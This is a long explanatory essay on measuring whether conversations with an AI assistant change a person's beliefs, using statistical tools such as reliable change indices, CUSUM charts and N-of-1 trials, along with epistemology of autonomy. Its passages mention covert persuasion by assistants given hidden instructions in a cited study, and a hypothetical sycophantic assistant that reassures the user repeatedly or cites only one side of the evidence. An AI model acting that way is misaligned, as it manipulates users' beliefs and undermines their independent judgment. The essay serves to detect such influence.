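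The diary form asked for insights and new perspectives after every session, which encouraged people to find some. Participants also seem to have rated their pre-chat mood only after the chat, so those ratings are open to recall bias. The study didn't measure how likely people thought anything was, so the shared wording could reflect new beliefs or just new vocabulary.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) used a daily diary to record how 25 patients consulted language models about their health. Over four weeks, the patients made 587 entries, from 8 to 28 each. The researchers then used some of the entries as interview prompts, asking patients to explain key decisions. Diary-based interviews are a good way to learn what people did and why, but a patient who has just been reminded of an old entry can't give an independent account of what they think now.

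An average can also depend on very few people. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked with a chatbot for a month, and their average openness to friendship with an AI rose from 2.73 to 3.05, or about seven steps on the answer scale across the whole group. Three people who went from "disagree" to "agree" account for six of those steps, while two others moved from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". The study had no comparison group, so even this small rise could be ordinary variation in people's answers.

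Assigning people to groups solves part of the problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. This lets researchers compare the effects of different kinds of conversation, but every group used a chatbot, as in the basic-income study.

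### A schedule for one person and one for a panel

The mother could divide her repeatable questions into two groups, each with its own control. The first group covers sleep, reading a son's messages, and Shakespeare, and the second covers sleep researchers, the cough medicine, and cycling. An "event" is any conversation of more than 20 minutes on a baseline topic, or any text on such a topic that she writes with the assistant and sends.

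| What she does | When | Minutes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten questions, with new forecasts in place of any that events have settled | January, May, September and the following January | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Answers one group of three and rates her confidence, alternating between the groups | The first Monday of each of the other nine months | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| Lists the dates and subjects of long conversations and jointly written texts | Every Monday | 52 × 2 = 104 |
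| Answers the question closest to an event, and a control | The next morning and six weeks later, for about six events | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| **Total** | | **235, or just under four hours** |

She does all of this before using the assistant that day. If four hours is too much, she should keep the four full sets, which take 80 minutes, and skip the rest.

A research panel can use random assignment to create a comparison, which she can't. Suppose a panel runs for 24 weeks and covers ten topics. The researchers randomly pick five topics for each participant and ask them not to discuss those five with any AI. If participants' answers change more on the other five, AI use is a likely reason, provided that people mostly follow the rule.

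Participants complete a 15-minute questionnaire at the start, in week 12 and in week 24 (45 minutes). In each of the 22 weeks between, they complete a two-minute survey, answering one or two rotating questions and listing the topics they discussed with an AI (44 minutes). In two of those weeks they also answer three 30-second prompts a day at random moments (21 minutes). The total is 110 minutes per person. A randomly chosen fifth of the panel completes only the first and last questionnaires, which takes 30 minutes, so the researchers can check whether the frequent questions changed people's answers. Paying participants should improve compliance, since m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research* cites a meta-analysis in which studies that paid participants had compliance rates about 7 per cent higher. Even so, if the panel responds like Howard and Lamb's students, about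 three in ten of the weekly surveys will be going unanswered by week 14.

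## Telling a real shift from noise in one person's answers

Suppose the mother opens her sealed baseline in September and finds that her credence that phones harm sleep has fallen from 85 to 60. The drop may not mean she has changed her mind, because people often answer the same question differently when nothing has happened to change their view. For *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) ran dozens of surveys that asked people the same two-option question twice within minutes, with similar questions in between. On average, 23 per cent switched answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had answered at random. On a seven-point question about environmental regulation, 53 per cent gave a different answer the second time.

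Better wording made little difference, but taking more time helped at first. People who spent two seconds on a question were about as consistent as chance, but beyond ten seconds the share who switched answers levelled off at 22 per cent. Jenke and King conclude that much of the noise comes from people, not from bad questionnaires. Most of their questions asked for a choice between invented candidates, and a mother's view of her own son may be steadier than such choices. She still needs to know how much her answers vary before she can tell whether 25 points is a lot.

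### How large a single change must be

Test-retest reliability, written r, measures how consistently people answer a question. Researchers ask many people the same question twice, close enough together that few will have changed their minds, and correlate the two sets of answers. An r of 1 means the first answers predict the second perfectly. An r of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people and 20 per cent is noise.

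Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used r to decide whether an individual psychotherapy client had really changed. Their reliable change index divides the difference between two scores by the amount such differences usually vary when nobody has changed:

RC = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. The formula includes the 2 because both scores contain error. According to the *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the original 1984 formula left it out. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, noise alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. In Jacobson and Truax's example, SD is 7.5 and r is 0.8, so the denominator is 4.74. A client who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16 and has reliably changed.

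With r at 0.8, the smallest difference that counts as a reliable change is 1.96 × √0.4, or about 1.24 SD. In the field experiment on basic income, one SD was about 34 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a single pair of before-and-after answers would have to differ by about 42 points. The mother's fall of 25 points is therefore not a reliable change. Its index is about 1.16 in size, and noise alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

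Her view may still have changed. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such results "indeterminate" because a real change can be too small to distinguish from noise.

He also warns that the usual size of a questionnaire's error depends on who is answering and in what circumstances. An r of 0.8 may be too high for a single opinion question. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* examined 293 questions from a long-running American survey and found 62 with a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 between 0.70 and 0.85. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions.

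The mother can measure her own noise instead of borrowing other people's figures. In January she answers eight credence questions, including some spares, and answers them again two weeks later without looking back. Suppose the differences are 0, 5, −5, 10, 0, −10, 5 and 15 points. She squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 7.9 points. This replaces the formula's whole denominator. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 15 points, or 18 after allowing for having only eight pairs. Her fall of 25 points is larger than either, so it now counts as a reliable change.

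The two conclusions differ because the second assumes her answers are much steadier than the average survey respondent's. They may be, but she may also have remembered some of them after two weeks, which would make them look steadier than they are. The true threshold is probably between 18 and 42 points.

### What more answers add

Averaging several answers cancels out some of the noise. If the errors are independent of each other, the number of answers needed on each side of the comparison is

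n = 2(1 − r) × (1.96 / d)²

where d is the size of the shift in SDs. The overt conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, and eight weeks of hints moved them by 0.034 SD.

| Reliability (r) | Smallest reliable change from one pair | Answers each side for 0.36 SD | Answers each side for 0.034 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.64 SD | 21 | About 2,330 |
| 0.80 | 1.24 SD | 12 | About 1,330 |
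| 0.90 | 0.88 SD | 6 | About 660 |

At a reliability of 0.8, you would have to answer the same question every day for more than three and a half years before starting to use the assistant, and for as long afterwards, to detect the effect of the hints.

With these numbers, she would still miss a true shift exactly as large as the threshold half the time, because noise would push the measured shift below it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, the usual target in research, she needs about twice as many answers, or roughly 24 and 2,700 on each side.

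If her noise is as low as her January test suggested, she needs far fewer answers. Detecting a 12-point shift would take two on each side, or four for an 80 per cent chance of catching it. Detecting a 1-point shift would still take about 240.

Real errors are not independent, however. If she slept badly all week or has just read an alarming article, several answers in a row will be off in the same direction. If she remembers what she wrote last time, she will repeat its error. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, which *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) defines as the correlation of a variable in one period with itself in another. If the error in each weekly answer has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 12 weekly answers contain about as much information as four or five independent ones. She would need about 35 weekly answers to match 12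 independent ones.

Some errors last so long that answering more often doesn't reduce them. Suppose each season raises or lowers all her answers by a random amount, typically 0.1 SD, or about 3 points. The averages for two seasons would have to differ by at least 0.28 SD before she could rule out chance, even if she answered every hour.

Someone working alone may therefore be able to detect a very large change from one pair of answers. With several answers from before and several from after, a fairly steady person may also detect a change as large as the one an overt conversation produced. No one can detect the effect of occasional hints this way, but a group study can because its thousands of answers come from different people, whose bad weeks mostly cancel out. Random assignment also means that the news and the seasons affect the groups alike.

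### Combining topics

Checking many questions separately makes a false alarm more likely. If the mother tests ten questions and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. So she shouldn't pick out the answer that moved most and build an explanation around it.

A better approach is to check whether her answers moved in the same direction, towards the assistant's views. Suppose she has discussed ten unrelated topics with the assistant and knows which side it took on each. By chance alone, each answer is equally likely to move towards the assistant's view or away from it. Nine or more of the ten would move towards it in only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns, or about 1 per cent of the time. Eight or more would do so about 5 per cent of the time. The overall pattern may therefore be unlikely to be chance even if none of the ten changes is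 large enough to count by itself.

This calculation assumes the topics are unrelated, but one conversation with a teacher could shift her views on phones, sleep and bedtime together. If her ten answers formed two groups of five, and the answers within each group always moved together, all ten would move towards the assistant by chance a quarter of the time. Someone also has to write down the assistant's side on each topic before anyone compares her answers. Otherwise, someone who sees that she has become more relaxed about cycling could easily decide that the assistant had been relaxed about it too. If an answer doesn't move, she leaves it out and recalculates the odds for the rest.

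Counting directions can also miss real influence. If the assistant had shifted all ten answers by 0.36 SD and r was 0.8, nine or more would move towards its view only about one time in six. Averaging the ten changes, after converting them to SDs, makes better use of the answers. It works like averaging repeated answers to one question, so answering questions on 12 unrelated topics once before and once after is about as informative as answering the phone question 12 times before and 12 times after. She can do this in two sittings, and repetition is less likely to affect her answers. But the average can only show a general tendency to move towards the assistant, not which topics were affected.

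### Using the control questions

The mother can use her control questions to adjust the reliable change index. *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* subtracted the average change in an untrained control group from the change in people who had the training, then divided by the usual error. The mother can do the same with topics instead of people. If her credence about sleep fell by 25 points and her credence on similar control questions fell by 10 on average, 15 points are left to explain.

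The subtraction adds noise from her answers to the control questions. With r at 0.8, the smallest change that counts rises from 1.24 to 1.75 SD with one control question, but only to 1.36 SD with the average of five. She should therefore average her answers to several control questions.

Control questions also improve the count of directions. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle, and if the assistant usually takes moderate positions, this drift will look like movement towards its views. The mother's sister could ask the same assistant about the control topics from her own account and note which side it takes. If nine of the ten discussed answers and five of the ten control answers moved towards the assistant's side, chance would produce a gap that wide about 7 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 1 per cent figure, but the comparison is fairer.

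### Slow trends and lasting changes

Even a reliable change may not last. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) compared two explanations of how people's answers to the same question vary over several years. In the first, new experiences shift a person's previous answer, and the changes persist. In the second, a person's answers vary around a settled level. The study tested both on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that Americans answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

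It takes at least three answers to tell a real shift from noise. If the mother's credence goes from 85 to 60 and then to 62, she has probably changed her mind. If it goes from 85 to 60 and then to 83, the September answer was probably noise. Kiley and Vaisey's data are from before people had chatbots, so they can't show how long an assistant's influence lasts, but they are a good reason to wait for her next full set of answers before drawing conclusions.

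For a slow trend, she can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from a starting level. Departures in the same direction accumulate, while random ones mostly cancel out. The British statistician E. S. Page devised the chart in the 1950s to monitor factory production, where a machine might gradually go out of adjustment without ever producing an obviously bad part.

Suppose the mother answers the sleep question every month, and her first few answers averaged 85. Her January test gave 7.9 points as the usual difference between two answers. Dividing by √2 gives the usual error in one answer, which is about 6 points. To look for a fall, she does the following each month:

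1. She subtracts the new answer from 85.
2. She subtracts an allowance of 3 points, half the usual error, so that trivial departures don't build up.
3. She adds the result to the running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative.
4. If the sum passes 24, four times the usual error, she treats it as a sign that her view has shifted.

| Month | Answer | 85 − answer − 3 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
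| February | 85 | −3 | 0 |
| March | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| April | 85 | −3 | 0 |
| May | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| June | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| July | 75 | 7 | 11 |
| August | 75 | 7 | 18 |
| September | 70 | 12 | 30 |

The sum passes 24 in September, when her answer is only 15 points below where it started. If she compared just two answers, she would need an 18-point difference to detect a shift. If her errors are independent, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 answers. Autocorrelation and a wrong starting level both make false alarms more common. For example, if her true level in January was 80, the chart would add about 2 points a month even if her view never changed. She should also chart a control question, since a similar rise in both charts would suggest a cause other than the assistant. To detect a rise in her credence, she would need another chart with the signs reversed.

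Her sister should keep the charts, because the mother is trying not to see her old answers before giving new ones, and she could tell from a running sum of 18 which way she has been moving.

### Experiments on oneself

None of these calculations can show what caused a change. To find the cause, the mother has to vary her use of the assistant deliberately. Medical researchers run this kind of experiment on single patients and call it an N-of-1 trial. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) describes a patient going through periods with two or more treatments in a planned order while researchers take repeated measurements.

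She could divide a year into six pairs of months and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether she discusses parenting with the assistant in the first month or the second. In the other month she asks friends or looks things up. She answers the same questions at the end of every month. The probability that her confidence would be higher in the month with the assistant in all six pairs by chance alone is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Without the coin toss, she might turn to the assistant in the months when she was already worried.

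*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024) lists autocorrelation, trends over time and carry-over as the main difficulties. An official American guide, quoted in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, defines carry-over as "the tendency for treatment effects to linger" after one treatment stops and another starts. A belief may last for years, far longer than the effect of a painkiller, which wears off in hours. If the assistant persuades the mother in February that the evidence on phones is thin, she will still remember this in March, even if the coin comes up tails.

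Carry-over can hide an effect completely. Suppose her credence starts at 85 and each month with the assistant permanently lowers it by 5 points. If she alternates months with and without the assistant, in that order, her answers are 80, 80, 75, 75, 70 and 70. Both sets of months average 75, so the experiment shows no effect even though her credence has fallen by 15 points.

Longer breaks help only if the effect fades. In the pilot study on social media, a one-sided conversation still had more than half its effect after three weeks and very little after nine, so the mother would need breaks of at least two months for an effect like that. Carry-over can also change the effect of the next period, since an argument may have less influence the second time she hears it. Alternating periods therefore work better for things that change back quickly, such as how often she checks a claim elsewhere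 or how sure she feels after making a decision.

Staggered starts work better for lasting beliefs because the mother doesn't have to unlearn anything. She picks five topics she has never discussed with the assistant and answers questions on all of them every month. She draws lots for the order, then starts discussing one in March, another in May, and so on. If each answer stays level until she starts discussing that topic and then shifts, a general cause such as her son growing older is an unlikely explanation. Five topics can be ordered in 120 ways, so the actual order has less than a 1 per cent chance of fitting her answers better than any other by coincidence.

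The method has a weakness, because beliefs about different topics affect each other. A conversation about phones in March might change her view on reading a son's messages before she is due to raise that topic in May. She also has to avoid raising topics early, and waiting would be unreasonable if her son had an urgent problem.

A well-run experiment of either kind can give fairly good evidence that discussing a topic with the assistant changed her answers. It can't show that the assistant's slant was responsible, since spending an hour thinking about the topic might have had the same effect. To test that, she could spend the same time reading about some of the topics instead of discussing them with the assistant. She also knows which months or topics involve the assistant, so her expectations may influence her answers. The result applies only to her, her topics and the version of the assistant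 she used.

### When the scale changes its meaning

A rating can also change because the person has started to use the scale differently. Researchers call this response shift. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* traces the term to a study in which Howard and colleagues asked people to rate their own dogmatism before and after a communication skills course. The course changed people's idea of what counts as dogmatic, so the two ratings were not comparable. The paper also describes someone who rates their chronic pain 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and rates the same chronic pain 5.

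*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) describes three forms that response shift can take. People's internal standards may change, as with the kidney stone. They may also give different weight to the parts of what they are rating, or come to understand the whole idea differently. The mother's confidence rating is vulnerable to all three. If she learns from the assistant how scientists test a claim, she may require much more evidence for an 8 out of 10 than she did in January. Her rating could then fall to 6 even though she feels just as sure as before. Her credence about sleep is less vulnerable because she worded that question precisely.

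The usual remedy in quality-of-life research is the then-test. After rating how they are now, patients rate how they were at the start, using their present standards. Researchers compare these two same-day ratings, and treat any gap between the new rating of the past and the original one as response shift. This works only if patients can remember their earlier state.

McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tested the then-test, which asks people to rate their earlier state again from memory, on 101 older patients in an Australian hospital. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients rated their health at 63.2 on average soon after admission and 72.5 at discharge, an improvement of 9.3 points. But at discharge they rated their health at admission as only 45.7, which made the improvement 26.7 points. A researcher using the then-test alone would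 conclude that the patients' standards had changed a great deal.

McPhail and Haines also asked patients what number they had originally given. The average reply was 47.5, almost 16 points too low, so faulty memory could account for most of the gap. But the patients always answered this question straight after the then-test and may have repeated the number they had just given. When McPhail and Haines adjusted for the memory error, the two ways of measuring improvement agreed closely, but this is arithmetically almost inevitable if patients give the same answer to both questions.

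The patients remembered being worse than they had reported at the time, which exaggerated their improvement. Recall bias usually works the other way with opinions. If the mother re-rated her January confidence in September, she would probably put it close to her September confidence, so the then-test would hide a real change.

Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering such questions before and after radiotherapy. In 102 of 162 answers to the then-test, patients thought of a different period than they had originally, described their condition differently, or both. A 78-year-old man, asked about his social life in the week before his first interview, answered about the time before his diagnosis. Patients also changed what they compared themselves with more often between the then-test and the rating of their present health, both given on the same day,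 than between the two ratings made weeks apart. The study was small, but it casts doubt on the main reason for using the method. According to *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, there is still no valid way to separate response shift from faulty memory in a then-test.

Fixed example cases avoid the need to remember. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* proposes having people rate short descriptions of invented individuals, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use for themselves. In January and again in September, the mother could rate how sure someone should be of a claim after reading one newspaper report of one study. If her answer falls from 6 to 3, and her rating of her own confidence about sleep falls by about as much, her use of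 the scale has probably changed more than her confidence has.

Quality-of-life researchers treat a change of standards as a nuisance to remove, but the mother wants to detect it, so her baseline includes the cough-medicine case.

Ratings of example cases are noisy too. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 invented patients, and 93 of them did so again three to six months later. Agreement between the two ratings of the same case ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating didn't change significantly for 13 of the 16 cases, so most of the movement looked random. Topp and colleagues doubt that the method can detect response shift, at least with their questionnaire. However, *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* found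 only small differences when the same people rated cases again. Its ratings may have been more consistent because each case described several aspects of a person's health together and people were reminded to identify with the person described.

If the reliability of such ratings is about 0.4, the rating of one case would have to move by more than 2 SD to count as a reliable change, while the average of ten unrelated cases would have to move by only about 0.7 SD. The mother should therefore write several cases about evidence on unrelated subjects, such as medicines, second-hand cars and school league tables, and compare her average ratings over time.

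## Telling learning from undue influence

Suppose the mother's later answers confirm that her credence about phones and sleep has fallen from 85 to about 60, and she has good evidence that talking to the assistant caused it. She may have learned that the research is weaker than she thought, or the assistant may have talked her out of a sound judgment. To tell which, she can check how accurate her forecasts are, how her credences moved, what reasons she can give, and how she came to the new view.

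### Whether her forecasts improved

Accuracy is the most direct evidence of learning, but only on questions whose outcomes become known. Suppose that in May a user put the chance that the town's new swimming pool would open by September at 60 per cent, and in June, after discussing it with the assistant, she raised it to 80. Under the Brier score (the squared distance between forecast and outcome), the change lowers her penalty by 0.12 if the pool opens, from 0.16 to 0.04, and raises it by 0.28 if it doesn't, from 0.36 to 0.64. Raising forecasts from 60 to 80 per cent therefore lowers her average penalty only if such events happen more than 70 per cent of the time.

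Suppose she made the same move on many unrelated questions and 80 per cent was exactly the right probability. She would need about 60 settled questions for an even chance of telling the improvement from luck, and about 125 for an 80 per cent chance.

Later forecasts also tend to be better because the event is closer. By June, she may have walked past the pool and seen water in it. It would be fairer to compare two sets of questions, each answered three months before the outcomes were due, one before she started using the assistant and the other after. A friend who doesn't use it could answer both sets too, in case the second was easier.

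She should make the forecasts without the assistant's help, because the people in Rani and colleagues' study judged news better with a chatbot but got worse at judging it alone. Even then, accurate forecasts about swimming pools don't show that she is right about sleep.

### How a rational credence moves

The mother can examine how her credences moved even if she never learns the truth. A rational person can't expect their credence to move, on average, in a known direction. If her credence were 85% and she expected the evidence she was about to see to lower it to 60%, she would already have a reason to hold it at 60%. If she expected it to fall because she would hear the same point thirty times, she would be expecting something other than evidence to sway her. She can still expect some movement, such as a likely small rise and an unlikely large fall, as long as the two average out to zero.

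She could therefore write down in January which way she expects each answer to move. In September, she would average the changes, counting a move in the expected direction as positive and a move the other way as negative. Over many questions, a rational person's average should be close to zero. This holds even if most of the guesses were right, because a few large moves the other way would cancel out many small ones. If her average is well above zero, either her January numbers weren't her honest best estimates or something predictable has been influencing her. Movement towards views of the assistant's that she didn't know in January is less suspicious, because a well-informed adviser would have the same effect.

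Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the principle into a test that needs only the credences. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, written as a fraction. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. For a rational person, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up surer.

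Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the credence in two heads is 25 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to 0 per cent and total movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 0 or 100 per cent, so total movement is 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

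The proof is short. If p is today's credence and p′ is the next one, then for a single step

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The first bracket is known today. The second averages zero, because a rational person's possible rises and falls balance out when weighted by their probabilities. The product therefore also averages zero.

| Credences, in per cent | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
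|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 50, 80, 50, 80, 50, 80 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 85, 60 (the mother) | 0.06 | −0.11 |

Someone whose credences often followed the first path would be growing more certain even though their credences moved surprisingly little. This can happen when people favour what they already believe, a habit that a sycophantic assistant might strengthen. Someone whose credences often swung back and forth, as in the second path, would be overreacting to new information or forgetting the old. A person who always adopts the view of their latest conversation would show this pattern. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such a person can still be well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, so a calibration check could miss the problem.

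A single path usually proves nothing, however, because a rational person could follow either of these. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. A rational observer's credence that he will win rises slightly with every day that passes without one, much like the first path. If two rivals take turns risking a gaffe, the credence can swing up and down for weeks. Only a very long series of swings would be evidence by itself. For a credence that starts at 50, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out a rational explanation with 95 per cent confidence once movement passes about 2.07, which would take 23 moves between 50 and 80. No single path can show too little movement.

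The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3. A change of 10 points adds 0.01, so it would take 300 such changes to reach that total. Ordinary noise in the answers also looks like excess movement. With the mother's usual error of 6 points, this noise would add about 0.007 at each step, compared with 0.01 for a real change of 10 points.

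The test also assumes that people's starting credences match the real odds. If parents who say 85 about claims like the one on sleep are right only half the time, good evidence will usually bring them down towards 50. They will then show too much movement even though they are learning. The mother's credences follow this pattern, which fits a correction of overconfidence as well as it fits undue influence.

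The test also can't detect an error in any step that starts from 50. If someone went from 50 to 75 on every question they discussed with an assistant, they would clearly violate the principle, but the test would miss it. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting steady drift towards one side, which is the pattern a slanted assistant would be most likely to produce. The simplest is to check whether the average change is zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of language models, uses a related check that would also work for people, testing whether a belief's present level predicts its next change. If high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the beliefs are becoming entrenched.

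Even a clear failure wouldn't be evidence of an assistant's influence. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, long before chatbots were common. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20 per cent, and people who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The mother might therefore give too much weight to a passing remark and too little to a good study, whoever tells her about them.

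### Reasons she can give unaided

The mother can also check what her new view rests on. Without opening the assistant, she lists the evidence for and against the view and where each item came from. She then looks up the sources to see whether they exist and support what she wrote. She also shows the list to someone who knows the subject and disagrees with her, such as a school nurse who sees tired children every morning, and tries to answer that person's objections.

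White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of the kind of answer the mother is looking for. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains his belief and gives him a good reason to hold it. "The assistant kept saying the evidence was thin" also explains the mother's belief, but how good a reason it is depends on how reliable the assistant is on this subject.

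This test can be too strict. Few people could trace their belief that smoking causes cancer to a particular study, or defend it against a determined statistician, but they are right to hold it. If the mother can't give her reasons, she has probably offloaded the belief, though it may still be true.

The test can also be too easy to pass. The people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments readily gave reasons for opinions they had never held. An assistant can supply the sources and the replies to objections along with the conclusion, and she may have just memorised them. Every item on her list might be accurate even if the assistant mentioned only the four studies that found no harm and left out six that did. The critic is most useful here, because a knowledgeable opponent is likely to know about the other six. She should ask the nurse what important evidence is missing rather than who won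 the argument, since winning may only show who argues better.

She should test her January view the same way. Its support came from her niece and two teachers. If the new view rests on two real studies and an incomplete reading of the rest, it is still better supported than the old one.

### Whether she would accept the process

A view can be accurate and well defended even if the person who holds it would be angry to learn how they came to it. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces.

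The philosopher John Christman developed an influential account of autonomy based on how a desire came about. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection itself must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extends the account from desires to values, character traits and many other states of mind, so it can reasonably cover beliefs too.

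Quante (2013) explains in *Autonomous by Default* that Christman later stopped requiring people to identify with a desire and required only that they not be alienated from it. Quante criticises this change, but the weaker condition suits everyday opinions better. People rarely embrace the way they acquired a view about bedtimes, though they would object to some ways of acquiring one.

A friend could apply the idea by writing the mother a one-page history of her change of mind. The friend might write that phones came up thirty times, that she asked five times whether she was being overprotective, and that the assistant agreed each time that she might be. The history might also note that the assistant cited only one study, in March. The mother could then consider whether she would have objected if she had seen this happening. She might well accept the March study but object to the assistant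 agreeing with her all five times. Participants in the basic-income experiment had more to object to, because some of their assistants had a hidden instruction to argue against them.

Her judgment of the process may depend on whether she likes the result. If she is relieved to have bought the phone, the reassurances may seem kind and sensible. The friend can reduce this problem by describing the process without mentioning the topic or which way she changed her mind, then asking whether it would be a good way for anyone to make up their mind. People can also reach the truth by a process they dislike, such as giving up a false belief to impress a new boyfriend, so objecting to the process doesn't show that the new belief is wrong.

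### Beliefs owed to a choice of university

It is a separate question whether learning about such a process should make her less confident in the belief. Philosophers have discussed this mainly through a story that G. A. Cohen told about himself. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts how Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on the world. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he believed in the distinction partly because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

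If every such discovery required people to give up a belief, they would have few left, because upbringing and chance affect almost all beliefs. White argues that Cohen should worry because equally capable people disagree with him, and that the discovery adds nothing to this worry. White also warns against requiring people to prove independently that their reasoning is reliable, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once. Vavova replies that the worry doesn't depend on disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt it.

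Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that people should become less confident only if the influence may have made them break their own standards of reasoning. He compares this to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair pilots' judgment while making them feel relaxed and confident. If a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, she should trust her calculation less, even if it is perfect. Similarly, if Oxford made students accept their teachers' arguments too easily by the students' own standards, Cohen should become less sure. But if Oxford and Harvard taught different standards and their students applied them faultlessly, Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason for doubt.

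In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter disagrees about the second case. If you believe God gave you your standards of reasoning because they were correct, you can explain why they are reliable. If you believe God chose them by tossing coins among many consistent sets, it would be a remarkable accident if yours were right, and you should trust them less even if you have never broken them. This seems right, and it suggests asking whether someone can explain why the standards they picked up from an assistant would be reliable. That is harder for habits learned from a sycophantic assistant than for the methods taught in a statistics course, which people have tested.

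Vavova's own proposal is the easiest to use. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, independent of the belief itself and the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which hidden cues in a video make half the participants misread data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The researchers then tell everyone about the cues but not who saw them. A participant can't argue that they must be in the unaffected half because pet therapy obviously works, since that assumes the belief in question. The principle applies only when people have a specific reason to suspect an error. It doesn't require them to prove that they are reliable, as the demand that White warns against does.

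In the basic-income study, the hidden instruction applied to 45 per cent of the participants, so if the researchers revealed the instruction but not the groups, each user of the assistant would be in much the same position as Vavova's participants. The hints moved attitudes by only about 1 point in 100 on average, so a very small correction would be enough. People who learned that a biased writing tool had helped with their essay would have reason to make a larger correction, perhaps 10 points. Both groups would know which way to correct, but the mother usually won't, because nobody has told her which way her assistant leans on phones.

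When the direction or size of an influence is unknown, investigating makes more sense than picking a new number. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases" in which learning about an influence is worrying and gives the person a reason to investigate, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The mother, for example, could spend an evening reading the sleep studies herself.

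### When the judge has changed too

All these methods except scoring settled forecasts depend on the mother's present judgment. In September, she decides which sources are good, which critic is well informed and which process is acceptable, but the assistant may have changed her standards for all three. If nine months of fluent answers have taught her to accept a confident summary, she will probably find her new view well supported, and she could apply her new standards perfectly without noticing a problem.

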